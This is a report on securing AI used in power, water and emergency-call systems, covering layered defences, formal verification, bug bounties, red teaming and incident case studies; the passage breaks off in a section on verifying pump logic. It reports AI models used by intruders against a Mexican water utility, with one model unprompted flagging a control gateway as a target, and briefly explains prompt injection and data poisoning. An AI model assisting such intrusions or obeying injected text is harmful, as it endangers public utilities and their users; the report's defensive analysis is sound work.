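# Securing AI that controls critical infrastructure: layered defences, formal verification, bug bounties and adversarial testing

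## What AI does in power, water and emergency systems, and the defences proposed for it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would quickly endanger the public, such as electricity, drinking water, sewage treatment and emergency services. Their operators have used statistical forecasts and automatic controllers for decades. Some have recently begun to use machine-learning models, which learn from data rather than follow rules written by an engineer, to forecast demand, set chemical doses and answer telephone calls. Security engineers propose four ways to protect these systems from attackers and from their own mistakes: layered defences, mathematical proof that critical components behave as specified, payments to outsiders who report flaws, and authorised attacks that test the system. How much each can achieve depends on where the AI sits between the operator and the machinery.

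### From the control room to the pump

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. The current draft of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, also counts building automation and transport systems as OT.

Suppose an operator at a water utility sees on her screen that a hilltop tank is running low. She is using the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software through which operators monitor and control equipment remotely. She clicks to start a pump some kilometres away, and SCADA sends the command over the utility's network to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pumping station. A PLC is a small industrial computer that repeats a short cycle many times a second, in which it reads sensors and other inputs,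 works through a stored program, and sets the outputs that switch equipment. On its next cycle, the PLC reads the start command and checks the conditions that an engineer wrote into the program, such as that there is water at the inlet and the motor is not overheating. If they hold, it closes a contact and current reaches the motor. A flow meter detects moving water, the PLC sends the reading back to SCADA, and the pump symbol on the operator's screen changes colour.

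Where an industrial process could cause an explosion, a fire or poisoning, engineers add a safety instrumented system, a separate controller used only to bring the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. For a pump, this controller has its own pressure sensor and its own way to cut the power. It stops the pump if the pressure gets too high, whatever the operator or the PLC has commanded, but this protection is reliable only while the controller stays separate.

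Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which ranks devices from the physical process at level 0 up to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* maps established and potential uses of AI to the levels of this model. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre within Australia's signals intelligence agency, issued this guidance in December 2025 with seven partner agencies from six countries.

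| Purdue level | In the pump example | AI uses on the agencies' map |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pump, flow meter, pressure sensor | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and the operator's screen | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
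| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, planning, office computers | Language models and agents, analysis of exported data |

On this map, predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in reply to text, typically sit at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data copied out of the OT network. The agencies give no count of installations, so the map is based on expert judgement, not a survey. However, Robert Lee, whose company Dragos sells OT security, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that early adopters, whom he does not name, are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms.

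### Prediction, advice, control and agents

Prediction is the least intrusive use of AI in these systems. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). A bad forecast can cost a lot of money, but it doesn't affect equipment until a person or another program acts on it.

In an advisory role, the software proposes a specific action and an operator decides. The Dutch grid company TenneT has a tool called GridOptions that suggests how to reroute power by changing the switching arrangement inside substations. Simple switching strategies of this sort could cut congestion on lines by 10 to 20 percent, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). People use the word "AI" loosely in this field. The developers of GridOptions, for example,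 proposed machine learning only as a later way to speed up the computation. In the United States, two water utilities near Washington are piloting AI that turns wastewater plant data into real-time guidance for operators. The project will run for 31 months, according to Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations*.

An AI system that advises operators is only as safe as their review of its advice, and they may have little time for that review. Belgian grid operators try to find a switching solution in under 30 minutes, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). The paper's optimiser does not calculate dynamic stability or short-circuit current, which leaves operators to run those calculations, if necessary, within the same 30 minutes.

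With learned control, the model's output sets the equipment without an approval step. Water plants already use it for chemical dosing, but its use for switching operations on the high-voltage grid is still at the research stage. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), learning-based methods "still fail in a significant fraction of scenarios". This judgement is based on a 2022 assessment, so it is weak evidence of how often newer methods fail.

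A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses which software tools to call, reads the results and decides what to do next. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built a research agent to support decisions in transmission control rooms and released its prompts, tool list and grid model. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is testing AI tools for grid operators in its own operations centre. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, these tools combine language models with encoded knowledge of physics because language models on their own produce false answers. For security, an agent's tool list matters more than its model, because adding a single tool that writes to a PLC would let an agent that could only run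 power-flow calculations control equipment.

### Three deployments

The clearest claim that AI directly controls power equipment comes from Dubai. The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority launched an AI gas-turbine controller at its Jebel Ali complex in 2025. Saseendran (2026) reports in *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network* that it controls the turbine autonomously with the help of a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the running machine. The source is the utility's chief executive, who spoke at a summit and gave no figures on errors or operator interventions. The authority's "virtual engineer", which it planned to start in June 2026, would mainly predict failures and recommend changes.

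South Korea offers a better-documented case of AI acting in a water system. The state water company, K-water, finished a pilot at its Hwaseong treatment plant in April 2022, and its *AI Water Treatment Plant* lists "autonomous operation" first among the plant's core technologies. According to slides from the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025), the system predicts how long water will stay in the sedimentation basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, then uses these predictions to set the chlorine injection rate. It also calculates an ozone dose from ozone readings and retention time, and a filter schedule from basin levels and the electricity tariff. The plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, and a summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government calls human involvement in the AI-calculated dosing rates "minimal". Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* adds that the contractors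 also built real-time pump scheduling. K-water planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. The city of Daejeon built its own AI system for injecting coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump and settle, and scheduled full operation from May 2025, as The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reported.

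Emergency call centres divide work between AI and staff by type of call. In Norfolk, Virginia, an AI system has answered the non-emergency police line since September 2026, while trained staff still take every 911 call. WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) reports that the system handles questions about police reports, storm shelters and overgrown grass, passes on calls that need police or firefighters, and has cut the non-emergency calls reaching staff by about a third. A second tool helps call takers and supervisors by transcribing 911 calls as they happen. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call taker answered more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months, with a staff member checking its work, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*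 gives December 4, 2026 as the start date for a similar service in Utah.

AI systems that answer non-emergency lines also have to recognise emergencies, because people in danger sometimes call the wrong number. San Diego County's system, in service since March 2026, can move a caller into the 911 queue, and Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* lists recognising such calls among the sheriff's requirements. The most useful figure would be the share of real emergencies that the software treats as routine, but neither WVTF nor CBS News reports it.

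### How such systems fail

An attacker can make a model fail by feeding it false sensor data, without touching the model itself. If someone alters the turbidity reading at a water treatment plant where a model sets chemical doses, the model will correctly calculate a dose from the false reading, but that dose will be wrong for the actual water. A dirty sensor has the same effect without an attacker.

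Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the examples from which the model learns. It is harder to notice afterwards because the wrong response may appear only under particular conditions. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that collecting process data in a central store can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect.

Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input that the system wrongly treats as an instruction. It affects only systems that take instructions in ordinary language. The text could be in a maintenance ticket, an e-mail or a caller's words. A language model receives its operator's instructions and this outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The consequences depend on which tools the model can use.

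Stolen access is the oldest route of attack. An intruder with an engineer's password can command equipment directly or change the AI's settings so that it issues the commands. Adding AI usually means adding accounts, vendor connections and sometimes a link to a cloud service, all of which create more access to steal.

The remaining routes to failure don't involve an attacker. Models drift, losing accuracy as conditions move away from the training data, as when a model trained on years of ordinary river conditions is used during a drought. A vendor's update can also change a model's behaviour overnight. AI programs have ordinary software faults too, such as crashes, late answers and misread units. Language models can fabricate plausible answers, and over-sensitive models raise false alarms that wear operators out.

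Problems can arise even when each AI works as designed. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulated runs of a power grid in which researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. Overall performance began to decline because the operators without AI could not understand the others' unexpected actions. Although this was only a simulation, it is a reason to test installations together as well as separately.

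After any of these failures, somebody has to work out the cause, but one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Lee similarly complains that, across OT in general, too many organisations record too little to tell an attack from a malfunction.

### Serious flaws and severity scores

A flaw is serious if it lets an attacker or a fault change the physical process, disable its protection or hide its true state from operators. In the pumping example, these would be a false start command, a safety controller that no longer trips, and a screen that shows a full tank while the tank is emptying. Call handling controls no physical process, so the nearest equivalent is a flaw that hides a real emergency from dispatchers.

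Software companies usually grade flaws differently, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, based on whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether they need an account, and how far they could then read, alter or halt the affected software. In an invented example, one flaw lets anyone on the internet read every file on a utility's billing server, and another lets someone with an administrator's account on one workstation rewrite the program that limits a chlorine pump. Under version 3.1 of the formula, the billing flaw scores 7.5 ("high") and the chlorine flaw 4.4 ("medium"), although only the chlorine flaw is serious in the sense above. The basic score measures damage to software and does not account for what the software controls. Version 4.0 lets a scorer record consequences for human safety, but this is optional. A count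 of "high" and "critical" findings therefore cannot show by itself whether a security programme protects the water supply.

### The four practices

Defence in depth uses several protective layers so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. An AI that sets chlorine doses might sit behind a fixed upper limit in the PLC, an independent chlorine sensor with an alarm, and an operator who can take over. A newer kind of layer, the safety gate, checks each command outside the AI and releases or blocks it according to its predicted physical effect. If two layers each miss one dangerous command in 100, and miss independently, both miss only one in 10,000. But layers share components, data sources and mistakes, so they can fail together. If one in ten of each layer's misses comes from a cause common to both, such as the same faulty sensor, both miss about one dangerous command in 1,000,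 and nearly all of those joint misses come from the shared cause. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and adding a third layer that reads the same sensor does little to prevent it.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do, in every case covered. For the pump, the specification might be that the motor is off whenever the outlet valve is shut, in every state the controller can reach. A proof tool either establishes this for all combinations of inputs and stored values or returns a sequence of events that breaks the rule. Testing cannot give the same assurance because it checks only a sample of cases. However, the proof applies only to the system as modelled. If the model assumes that the valve sensor is always correct, the pump can run against a closed valve when the sensor sticks, even though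 the proof is still valid.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting valid security flaws within a stated scope. The organisation publishes the scope, a researcher sends a report, and staff reproduce the flaw and grade its severity. Payment usually rises with the grade. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public promise to accept flaw reports made in good faith, but without payment. Both bring in people the organisation would never have hired. A utility has good reason to keep live OT out of scope, because a stranger's test could stop a pump. If payment depends on a generic severity score, researchers will look for the flaws that score highest.

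Adversarial testing covers all authorised attempts to make a system fail. Red teaming is the form in which testers imitate a real attacker, pursuing a goal by whatever route they choose. Testers can work on the live utility, under tight rules, or on a testbed, a laboratory copy or simulation of a plant where attacks won't harm the public. A successful attack proves that there is a way in, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since another team might have succeeded. Success on a testbed carries over to the real plant only as far as the two are alike.

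### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance that CISA, the Australian centre and their partners issued on December 3, 2025 draws on most of these ideas. Its starting rule is to add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, according to the announcement for one of the partners (NSA, 2025). The guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, but the agencies say operators may also apply it to older automation.

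CISA and ASD's ACSC chiefly recommend limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI does update control logic, they want thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement. Hwaseong already departs far from this advice, with minimal human involvement in dosing.

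The agencies also prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI, ideally by one-way transfer, and the AI has no standing connection back in. An intruder who takes over the AI then gets a copy of the readings but has no path to the pumps. This works very well for AI that predicts or advises, but it cannot fully protect learned controllers, because they have to send commands back to the OT network.

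The agencies also ask operators to ensure that each AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to set in advance the performance and safety thresholds at which that happens. Manual control depends on staff who still know how to run the plant, and the agencies warn in the same document that relying on AI erodes that skill.

The agencies recommend that operators test the AI first on purpose-built equipment, where rough simulations let them repeat tests quickly, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. They also recommend regular red teaming, and logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

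The agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may be unreliable and can fabricate information. Safety here means functional safety, the work of a safety instrumented system, so the judgement leaves room for language models that summarise logs or plan maintenance. Models have improved since December 2025, but a lower average error rate does not resolve three other problems. Developers usually build randomness into the models' output, auditors struggle to trace the models' reasons, and the agencies doubt that AI systems can meet the certification standards that safety equipment must pass.

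The guidance is a fair record of professional opinion, since nine security agencies agreed on it and companies including BP, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks contributed. It is limited as evidence because its reference list contains no trial of any measure it recommends.

### What binds operators

Every action in the joint guidance is voluntary. The firmest legal duties come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or if they evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch. Developers of such systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, design for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Those who use the systems also have duties, including oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, in force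 since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for these listed uses.

The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it serves safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and electrical grids. It gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for such AI systems, including testing before deployment, impact assessment and human oversight, or stop using the systems. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover city water departments or private power companies.

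NIST is writing a profile for infrastructure operators, a version of its general AI risk framework adapted to their needs. So far it has published only a two-page plan, dated April 7, 2026. In that plan, *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) promise to address deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and resistance to attack, and ask operators for use cases. The finished profile will be non-binding guidance. Searches for it may need both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", because NIST is now changing the first term to the second in its communications under an executive order of September 29, 2026. NIST is also revising its general OT security guide, with comments open until November 30, 2026, but AI is not among the changes it has announced.

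Large North American power companies must meet binding cybersecurity standards, but these were designed for conventional software. One of them, CIP-010, requires a company to record a baseline configuration for its critical systems and to control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor can update the model behind an AI tool and change how the tool behaves without altering anything in that baseline. The utility's change process may therefore never detect the update.

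## Case reports of attacks and failures

Most official guidance on AI in OT rests on expert judgement. Incident reports are firmer evidence because they describe flaws that caused problems at working utilities. The largest recent set covers attacks on US water systems in July 2026. The attackers targeted ordinary controllers, not AI, but an AI system running one of those plants would have depended on the same controllers, passwords and network links.

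### The US water attacks of July 2026

On the morning of July 27, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline to find out why, and the city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while they drew on a storage tank. Workers then took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, Braham's officials learned from state IT staff that other towns had the same problem.

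A cyberattack affected technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). One city, Maple Plain, declared a brief state of emergency. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight, and NPR also lists outages in New Jersey and Michigan.

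In their July 30 alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency explain that the attackers reached PLCs over the internet, changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords. The FBI had seen this only on two small Rockwell Automation models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. In the pumping example, SCADA would keep sending its start command to an address where no PLC answered, the operator's screen would stop updating, and an engineer's old password would no longer work.

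The harm depended on the PLC model, whether the PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Utilities reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. The flaws left operators at some plants unable to monitor their equipment and disrupted the water supply at others.

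At least one organisation found discrepancies across several sites in its ladder logic, the diagram-like code in which engineers write PLC programs, and reported that someone had modified the project files. This is worse than a lockout, which operators notice when they can't log in, because a PLC running an altered program may look normal until the process reaches the condition that the attacker changed.

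The published counts measure different things. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by July 30, and CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* put the number of states at a dozen or more on August 6. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported that CISA later counted over 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that attackers had targeted during July, most often through a PLC wired directly to a cellular modem. Targeting includes failed attempts, so CISA's count does not measure how many utilities lost control of their systems.

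Those modems help explain how one method worked in so many towns. Operators, vendors and contractors install them to reach distant pumps and tanks, and CISA warns that a utility may have no record of them and that routine scans may miss them. The FBI and EPA also noticed that several victims had similar networks, which third parties had set up. This is a common-cause failure, in which a contractor repeats the same flaw at every utility it serves. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that in August a ransomware group leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a supplier to the water sector. One security executive quoted there said the files include system designs and customers' configurations, which would help an attacker prepare for many utilities at once.

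Two defences proposed for AI would have done little against this attack, because both rely on the utility controlling the PLC. A safety gate that checks commands as they leave the AI does not check commands that an intruder sends straight to the PLC. A proof that the PLC's program is correct stops applying once someone replaces the program, and it does not cover who can change the device's address.

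### The wider campaign in advisory AA26-097A

The July attacks came four days after federal agencies updated a warning about very similar intrusions. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and other agencies, 2026, advisory AA26-097A) describes a campaign that had disrupted PLCs in government facilities, water systems and energy companies since at least March 2026. The agencies assess that an Iran-affiliated group is behind it. The group connected to badly configured PLCs using the manufacturers' own programming software, so it needed no exotic tools.

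When the FBI, CISA and other agencies first published the advisory on April 7, they reported that the intruders had copied the PLCs' project files and altered the data on operators' screens. In the July 22 update, the agencies reported that the intruders had also changed and deleted program logic, which disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without alerting anyone. At one victim, the intruders loaded a project file that preserved the equipment's normal operating logic but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits.

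This campaign fits all three parts of the definition of a serious flaw. Where the shutdown logic runs on the same PLC as the pump control instead of a separate safety controller, anyone who can rewrite the pump program can also remove the shutdown. An AI controller adds to the risk because it would accept the falsified data as readily as an operator would and might respond to it faster.

In April, the agencies had already recommended the main remedy, which was to take PLCs off the public internet and put remote access behind a secure gateway. Some PLCs have a physical switch, and the agencies also advised operators to set it to "run", which blocks remote changes to the program. More than three months later, attackers still found over 100 exposed water and wastewater systems to target. Operators had an even earlier warning in November 2023, when a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard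 began a campaign that compromised at least 75 devices in the United States.

Small utilities have few legal duties that would force the change. Federal law requires community water systems to assess their security risks only if they serve more than 3,300 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). That threshold would exempt a city of Braham's size. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include the cybersecurity of OT in their regular inspections of water systems. It withdrew the requirement in October 2023, after opponents challenged it in court.

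### The dispute over attribution

The agencies blame Iranian-affiliated hackers for the campaign in AA26-097A, but they have not formally blamed anyone for the July attacks on water systems. President Trump told reporters on July 31 that he didn't think Iran was responsible (Vicens, 2026, *Trump says Iran not to blame for Minnesota cyberattack*), and he blamed Minnesota instead. The state's IT agency said it had not attributed the activity to anyone, according to a Newsweek report relayed by the partisan site The Western Journal in *Trump Shoots Down Claims Iran Attacked US Water Systems* (2026). According to the same report, investigators were considering whether the attackers tried to make their work look Iranian.

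The evidence for Iranian involvement is mostly circumstantial or anonymous. The attacks came during a war between the two countries and resembled the campaign in the advisory. An unnamed cybersecurity expert told NPR of intelligence linking the attacks to the Revolutionary Guard. However, neither Iran's government nor the best-known groups linked to it had claimed them when NPR reported. According to *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without directly presenting evidence against it. The advisory also does not name the attacked PLC models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, but this is weak evidence against a link because the agencies describe the group as opportunistic.

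The official position changed little afterwards. Federal officials had still made no formal link to Iran by August 19, according to Reuters' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. Combs (2026), in *FBI working with private sector and US allies to respond*, reported that the FBI declined in September to comment directly on Iran and the water systems. A later timeline in Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails* describes Iranian involvement as suspected.

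Who carried out an attack matters less for engineering than for diplomacy. A programmable logic controller that accepts connections from anywhere is open to both foreign states and criminal gangs, and the remedy is the same.

### The 2003 blackout and the 2014 emergency-call outage

Operators can also lose track of a system's condition without any attack. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stalled soon after 2:14 p.m. and gave no sign that it had stopped. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. According to the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the main server then failed, the backup took over with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The backup protected against broken hardware, but it ran the same software on the same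 data, which made this a common-cause failure.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. The regional coordinator might have noticed, but for much of the afternoon it had no reliable state estimate, which is a calculation of the grid's voltages and flows from incomplete and noisy measurements. This was partly because an analyst had turned off the estimation program's automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to turn them back on. The failures then spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect dangerous conditions, kept most lines and generators from being damaged, though some relays also helped spread the blackout.

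The alarm fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program use the same data with unlucky timing. GE, which made the software, said it had run for more than three million hours without anyone encountering the fault, as Kevin Poulsen reported in *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (2004). That record is a strong argument for formal verification, which can examine every ordering of events, including those that never occurred in three million hours of service. Verification would not have addressed the untrimmed trees, which the task force also counted among the causes of the blackout.

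The 911 outage of April 2014 came from a simpler mistake. A routing centre in Colorado, run by the contractor Intrado, numbered each emergency call using a counter that someone had set a maximum for. When the count reached that maximum, the software stopped assigning numbers and the calls did not go through. The Federal Communications Commission's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014) reports that more than 6,600 calls to 81 call centres in seven states were lost over up to six hours. A second routing centre in Miami was working throughout, but the system did not switch to it automatically. The software had also classed its warnings as low priority, so staff took hours to find the cause and move the traffic.

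Formal verification could have exposed this flaw, but only with the right specification. A proof tool checking "Every incoming call receives a route" would have returned the case where the counter reaches its limit, but "Every numbered call receives a route" would have passed. An ordinary test would have missed the fault unless the tester had thought to start the counter near its maximum. The AI call takers in the previous section depend on the same kind of routing, so they cannot help callers whose calls never get through.

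### Ukraine's grid and the Triton attack

On December 23, 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), they had acquired legitimate login details and opened breakers remotely, in some cases through the companies' own control software. They also wiped computers, damaged communication devices at substations and scheduled shutdowns of backup power for servers. The attack hit several layers at once, including those operators would have used to recover. Crews restored supply within hours by closing breakers by hand at the substations.

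The attack of December 17, 2016 was smaller but more automated. It struck one transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off power to part of the city for about an hour. Staff again restored power manually. *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), from the same department, describes how the malware could bypass the operator's screen and send breaker commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses. The breakers could not distinguish these commands from legitimate ones. A safety gate might have blocked them by predicting their effect, but it would have had to be near the breakers, downstream of anything the attackers controlled.

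In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders targeted the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The US Department of Justice, in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022), alleges that a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute and his co-conspirators installed malware designed to stop the plant's safety controllers from working while everything appeared normal. These controllers accept a new program only when a physical key is in the "program" position. The plant had left the key in that position and had connected the safety system to a network that the intruders could reach.

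The plant escaped harm partly because the attackers made a mistake. Each safety controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results. The security company FireEye investigated and found that a check between the processors failed while the malware was in place, which made the controller shut the plant down. The Justice Department counts two such emergency shutdowns. Without that mistake, the three results would have matched and the processors would have run the attackers' code, because redundancy protects against a broken processor but not against a bad program loaded onto all of them.

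### Attackers who used AI

Attackers used AI in a 2025–2026 campaign against several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos studied the campaign with another company, Gambit Security. According to WaterWorld's summary, *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the unidentified intruders used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to survey networks, write tools and attack passwords. One of the tools was a program of about 17,000 lines. Dragos reports that Claude, unprompted, identified a gateway platform connected to the utility's operations as a potentially critical target.

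The intruders tried to get from the office network into the control systems and failed, and Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised any operational system. It also found no new technique for attacking industrial equipment. The AI models sped up work with methods that were already public. Dragos sells OT security and gains when utilities take AI-assisted attacks seriously, but these two findings are easier to trust because they make its account less dramatic. The case supports the narrow claim that AI can shorten the time between an office break-in and an attempt on the control systems.

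On August 19, 2026, federal agencies said attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to study Siemens PLCs in the United States and prepare ways into them (NSA, 2026). The NSA called this "reconnaissance and capability development", which describes preparation, not physical damage.

### Flaws, layers and the practices that might have helped

The last column below lists practices that could plausibly have found the flaw or stopped its effect. These are judgements made in hindsight, and no one has tested the practices against these events.

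| Case | Flaw | Layer that failed | Layer that held | Practice that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US water systems, July 2026 | PLCs open to the internet | Network boundary, passwords | Manual operation, stored water | Adversarial testing; a vulnerability disclosure policy |
| AA26-097A campaign, 2026 | Exposed PLCs that accepted altered programs | Access control, then alarms and shutdown logic | Unclear | Defence in depth, with a separate safety controller; adversarial testing |
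| Blackout, 2003 | Race condition in alarm software | Alarms, backup server, state estimate | Relays that protected equipment | Formal verification |
| 911 outage, 2014 | Preset limit on a call counter | Call routing, alarm priorities, automatic switchover | Second routing centre, once staff switched to it | Formal verification; adversarial testing |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control with stolen logins | Login checks, operators' computers, backup power | Manual switching at substations | Adversarial testing; defence in depth |
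| Ukraine, 2016 | Breakers that obeyed any well-formed command | Boundary of the control network | Manual switching | Defence in depth, including a safety gate near the breakers |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controller on a reachable network, key in "program" | Separation of the safety system | Check between processors, which shut the plant | Adversarial testing; defence in depth |
| Mexican water utility, 2025–2026 | Office-network weaknesses, not specified in WaterWorld's summary | Office network | Apparently the boundary around the control systems | Adversarial testing |

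Defence in depth could be listed in every row, because after any accident it is easy to name one more layer that would have stopped it. The cases are more useful for showing how layers should differ. A copy of the same alarm software did not help FirstEnergy, but a hand-operated pump in Braham and hand-operated breakers in Ukraine did help, because they did not depend on the compromised computers.

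Formal verification suits the two software faults well but the intrusions poorly, because the model that a proof covers usually excludes an intruder with a valid password. Adversarial testing is better suited to the intrusions. A tester who imitates an outsider should find an exposed PLC or a safety controller on the wrong network, unless the way in is a modem that nobody has listed, but would probably have missed a race condition that had stayed hidden for three million hours.

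None of these cases clearly supports paying outsiders to find flaws. An outsider can spot a PLC on the public internet without touching the plant, so a disclosure policy that paid no rewards might have brought in a warning about the July flaws. But the agencies had been publishing that warning since April, and a small utility also needs someone who can act on it. Outsiders had little chance of finding the alarm fault or the call counter, because both were inside proprietary systems they could not lawfully examine.

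### AI at the controls, and the limits of case reports

None of these eight cases involves an attack on AI that was running infrastructure, or a failure of such AI, but they don't establish whether either has happened at a working utility. Their absence from the list is weak evidence that such AI is safe, because few utilities let AI control equipment and an AI fault can be hard to recognise. If a model doses too much chlorine after a sensor drifts, the incident log may record a sensor fault. Wilden's expert doubted that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, which is a reason to expect AI faults to be recorded as something else.

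Case reports also cannot give rates. The United States has nearly 144,000 regulated public drinking-water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service, and CISA counted over 100 targeted systems in July. Dividing the second figure by the first gives less than 0.1 percent, which means little because CISA's count also includes wastewater systems and most of the 144,000 utilities may have had no exposed PLC. A useful rate would divide the number of controllers that attackers actually changed by the number exposed.

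Many events never become public cases. The FBI's count of states depends on utilities noticing problems and reporting them. Lee, the head of Dragos, told NPR that he knew of victims outside the water sector but did not name them. The Greek site Newsbomb, relaying NBC in *Ιρανικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις κατά κρίσιμων υποδομών των ΗΠΑ*, reports that a cyberattack stopped a British power station for four days in July and that a Western official said Iran was the suspect. The report does not identify the flaw or the layer that failed, so engineers cannot use it to choose a defence.

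The column of layers that held is also biased. Braham's staff could run their pump by hand, but we would need surveys to learn how many other utilities could. Defences that work early leave the least evidence, so a water utility that read the April advisory, put its PLCs behind a gateway and had no incidents in July appears in none of these reports.

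## Proofs about control software and operating systems

Formal verification looked most useful in the two incidents that began with faulty software, the stalled alarms of 2003 and the 911 call counter of 2014. To prove anything about such software, engineers must first choose a model of it, a rule it must satisfy and a set of assumptions.

### A proof about a pump

Suppose a pump draws water from a tank, and the rule is never to run the pump when the tank is below the low mark, at 20 percent. On each cycle, the PLC reads a start button, a stop button and a level sensor, then carries out two instructions:

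- If someone presses start and the level is at least 20, switch the pump on.
- If someone presses stop, switch the pump off.

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of a team that attacked formally verified vehicles, describes four steps for checking such a program. Engineers first model the program's surroundings. Here, anyone may press either button at any time, and the level may take any whole value from 0 to 100. Next they write the specification, which requires the pump to be off at the end of every cycle if the level is below 20. Then they model the program itself, by hand or with a tool that extracts the model from the code. Finally, a checking tool compares the program's possible behaviour with the specification.

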